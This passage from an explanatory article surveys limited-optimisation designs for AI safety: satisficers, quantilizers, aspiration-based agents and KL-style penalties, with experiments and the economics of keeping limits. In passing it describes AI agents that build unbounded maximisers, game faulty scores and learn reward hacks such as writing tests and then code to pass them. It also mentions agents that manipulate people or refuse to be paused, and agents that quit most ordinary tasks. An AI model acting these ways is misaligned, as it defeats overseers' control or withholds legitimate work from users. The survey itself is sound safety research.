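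The agent could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser. Suppose an AI needs at least a 95 per cent chance of delivering 1,000 paperclips by Friday. It would have a 96 per cent chance if it arranged the purchases and deliveries itself, and a 99.9 per cent chance if it launched another AI that maximises the chance of delivery. Both plans meet that threshold, but the other AI might go on gathering resources after the paperclips have arrived.

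One reader asked why an agent that was already meeting its standard would change. It might not, but sometimes a satisficer can't meet its standard without changing. Another reader imagined Sally, a satisficer on a game show who needs an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would always take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and get ten when she wins, which raises her expected total to nine. Someone replied that she could choose her whole strategy in advance, including the refusal. She would then not need to rewrite herself, but she would act as a maximiser would.

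Armstrong's argument shows only that the standard allows the agent to create a maximiser. Whether it does depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. It might, for example, prefer modest plans because a bid for power would provoke opposition. Designers could try to forbid the agent to create maximisers, but Armstrong thinks the ban would have to be extremely well written. The ban might also be too narrow, since a machine that kept copying itself and making paperclips could be dangerous without maximising anything.

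### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers fills this gap by specifying how the agent chooses. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, with the probability that she would do each.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction of the distribution, called *q*. If *q* is 0.01, it keeps the best 1 per cent.
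4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

chance that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ chance that a person takes it / *q*

Suppose a person would take some harmful action once in a million decisions. If *q* is 0.01, the probability that the quantilizer takes it is at most one in 10,000 (0.000001 / 0.01). A maximiser would take it every time if the action had the highest expected utility.

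Adding up this limit over all actions gives Taylor's bound, under which a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the ordinary distribution. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

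The next table shows what a designer gives up by choosing a larger or smaller *q*. It assumes that the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the one-in-a-million action scores highest but does damage worth a million points, so an ordinary person does an average of 1 point of damage per decision.

| *q* | Average score | Chance of the harmful action | Expected damage | Score minus damage |
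|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies a person) | 50 | 1 in a million | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about −900 |

The best value of *q* here is about 0.14. Below that, the score hardly improves, while the expected damage grows tenfold with each row. A real designer wouldn't know how much damage ordinary actions do, so she couldn't calculate the best value and would have to leave a safety margin.

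MIRI argues that this design can avoid Armstrong's objection, because a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely hand a decision to a maximiser if people rarely do. This protection weakens if handing work to powerful optimisers becomes common.

### What the bound assumes

The quantilizer's bound is relative to ordinary behaviour, so it is useful only if ordinary behaviour is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas a strong optimiser might choose only among bad apples. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

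An agent can do harm even if it chooses from actions that are harmless on average. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have side effects worth +1,000 and the other half have side effects worth −1,000. The average is zero, but if the agent's ranking ignores side effects, its top 1 per cent could consist entirely of harmful actions. Taylor's bound still holds, but because the expected harm of ordinary actions is already 500, it only limits the agent's expected harm to 50,000. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, copying people or optimising the score can give a better guarantee.

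Rare actions are also hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system takes a harmful action in fewer than one in a million decisions, a tester would have to see about three million decisions with no harmful action. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could take the harmful action as often as once in 100 decisions.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of acting harmfully in each decision, the chance of at least one harmful action in 10,000 decisions is about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the person. The problem is worse when harm requires several steps. Suppose a disaster takes two unusual steps, and a person would take each with a probability of one in 1,000, and both with a probability of one in a million. If the agent applies *q* = 0.01 to each step separately, it may take each with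 a probability of one in ten, and both with a probability of one in 100. If it applies *q* once to the whole plan, the probability is at most one in 10,000. An agent that works for months would therefore have to choose among complete plans, and its designers would need to know how likely a person was to follow each one.

### A test in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, each with a score that didn't quite match what the designer wanted. In one, a car in a valley should reach a finishing line on a hill, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the score rewards it for leaning. The third is a pinball game in which the designer doesn't want players to trap the ball between two bumpers, but they can collect points by doing so.

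The quantilizers learned to copy the highest-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human attempts. Carey compared them with a system that copied all the attempts and with one that learned to maximise the score. The maximiser exploited the faulty score in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed it by the designer's standard. But they clearly beat copying all the attempts only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

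Most of the protection in these games therefore came from imitating people, and selecting the best attempts usually added nothing. The theory also failed to predict where quantilizers would do well. It offered a guarantee only for pinball, but quantilizers did best in the hopping game. In a later post, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey suggests quantilizers are most useful when some fairly common actions are much better than average.

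An approximate quantilizer could use a model that imitates people to suggest 100 plans, then carry out the one with the highest score. If each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that any of the 100 is harmful is at most one in 10,000. But this relies on the model imitating people accurately, even in their rarest actions. A researcher replying to a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

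### Aiming for a level

Other designs aim for a particular result and don't treat exceeding it as better. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig, works on agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations, instead of quantities to maximise. In the simplest case, the aspiration is an average result. An agent that should make ten paperclips on average might choose with equal probability between a method that makes six and one that makes fourteen. In a longer task, the agent sets a new aspiration for each situation that might follow, so that together they average ten. Counting the paperclips again wouldn't change the expected number, so the agent has no reason to do it.

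Usually, many plans meet the same aspiration. Picking one at random would be safe only if dangerous plans were rare, so the researchers want to use separate safety criteria to choose among them. They have proved that the basic method reaches its target on average if the target is feasible. However, individual results can still be far from the target, since a 10 per cent chance of 100 paperclips and a 90 per cent chance of none also averages ten. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) deals with the case where a designer sets targets for several quantities at once.

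Another proposal softens maximisation and changes what the agent maximises. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide variety of goals. It concludes from an experiment in a small simulated grid world that such agents might be safer than ones that maximise an outside reward. But it warns that they might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause them, so a softer maximiser can still have a reason to resist being switched off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) repeats these warnings as hypotheses.

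*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that still maximises expected reward but is pessimistic about unfamiliar schemes. It learns to expect high rewards from familiar situations, then avoids new ones in which it can't rule out low rewards. It leaves exploration to mentors, so it stays out of irreversible situations that they would avoid. The protection again depends on the people the agent follows, because if they take reckless risks, it can get into trouble too.

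### What do limits do to performance?

Experiments with language models have mostly tested narrower forms of restraint. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as a request to give someone access to a house that didn't specify which of two people with similar names was meant. One version of the prompt included an instruction to quit if the agent couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Another model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

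| Model | Safety without the instruction | Safety with it | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The small loss of helpfulness is encouraging, but most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, and the tasks were designed to go wrong. A model that quit 72 per cent of ordinary office tasks would lose its users. The experiment also tested quitting when unsure, so it doesn't show whether an agent would stop once it was sure enough, as a satisficer does.

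*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to safety. Its method, SafeThink, keeps a reasoning model's safety score above a threshold instead of maximizing it, since maximizing it could make the model too cautious to answer well. The paper reports better safety without worse reasoning, although the result depends on how good the safety score is. The threshold applies only to safety and doesn't limit how hard the model pursues its task.

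Stronger limits might improve results even by the designer's own standard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent with a fixed goal that only roughly describes the outcomes its designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than an untrained one unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about her wishes. They then limit the agent by having it maximise

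*λ* × expected score − distance from ordinary behaviour

where *λ* sets how hard it optimises. They prove that, however little the designer has told the agent, some goal and some positive *λ* give a better result than no optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a useful setting exists, but not how to find it before the agent does harm.

This limit is also less strict than a quantilizer's. The agent multiplies an action's ordinary probability by e<sup>*λ* × score</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a one-in-a-million action scores 20 and everything else scores 0. The agent takes that action about 2 per cent of the time when *λ* is 0.5, and 99.8 per cent of the time when *λ* is 1. A high enough score can make an action likely however rare it ordinarily is, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as it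 ordinarily is. Developers often use this kind of penalty in training to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect limits on the amount of optimisation to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, safe or not, and so would reduce performance significantly. It is more positive about training an agent only on short-term results and on people's approval of its steps. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this stopped language models from learning multi-step reward hacks, including in a task where a model writes tests and then code to pass them. The approach limits how far ahead training rewards the model for planning, but not how well the model does each step.

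### Would competition remove the limits?

If a limit reduces an AI's performance, developers have a reason to remove it when their rivals don't have one. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the promise of very capable AI is that it could solve problems people don't know how to solve, such as curing cancer. A quantilizer that chooses among actions people might take is unlikely to find such a solution. The limit may also be easy to remove, since *q*, *λ* and a 95 per cent standard are all single settings. Some standards also rise without anyone changing them. For example, a trading AI that only has to match the average fund must perform better whenever other funds improve.

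However, customers don't always want the most powerful optimiser. A company that hires an agent to book travel gains little from a slightly cheaper flight and may lose a lot if the agent breaks into an airline's computers to find it. If unlimited agents often fail in this way, a developer can win customers by selling limited ones. In the experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues, the instruction to quit was easy to add and hardly affected the average helpfulness score.

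Competition also favours some early stopping because it saves money. This is weaker protection, since the saving matters less when computing gets cheaper or a customer pays more.

Whether a developer gains by removing a limit on its AI depends largely on how much of the resulting harm it would have to pay for. Suppose removing the limit earns the developer an extra $10 million a year but adds a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so society is better off if the limit stays. A developer that would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage has an expected loss of $5 million a year, so it still gains by removing the limit. If it would have to pay for all the damage, it does better to keep the limit, even if a rival has removed theirs. Liability rules could therefore change which design wins, but only for accidents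 small enough that the developer could pay for the damage.
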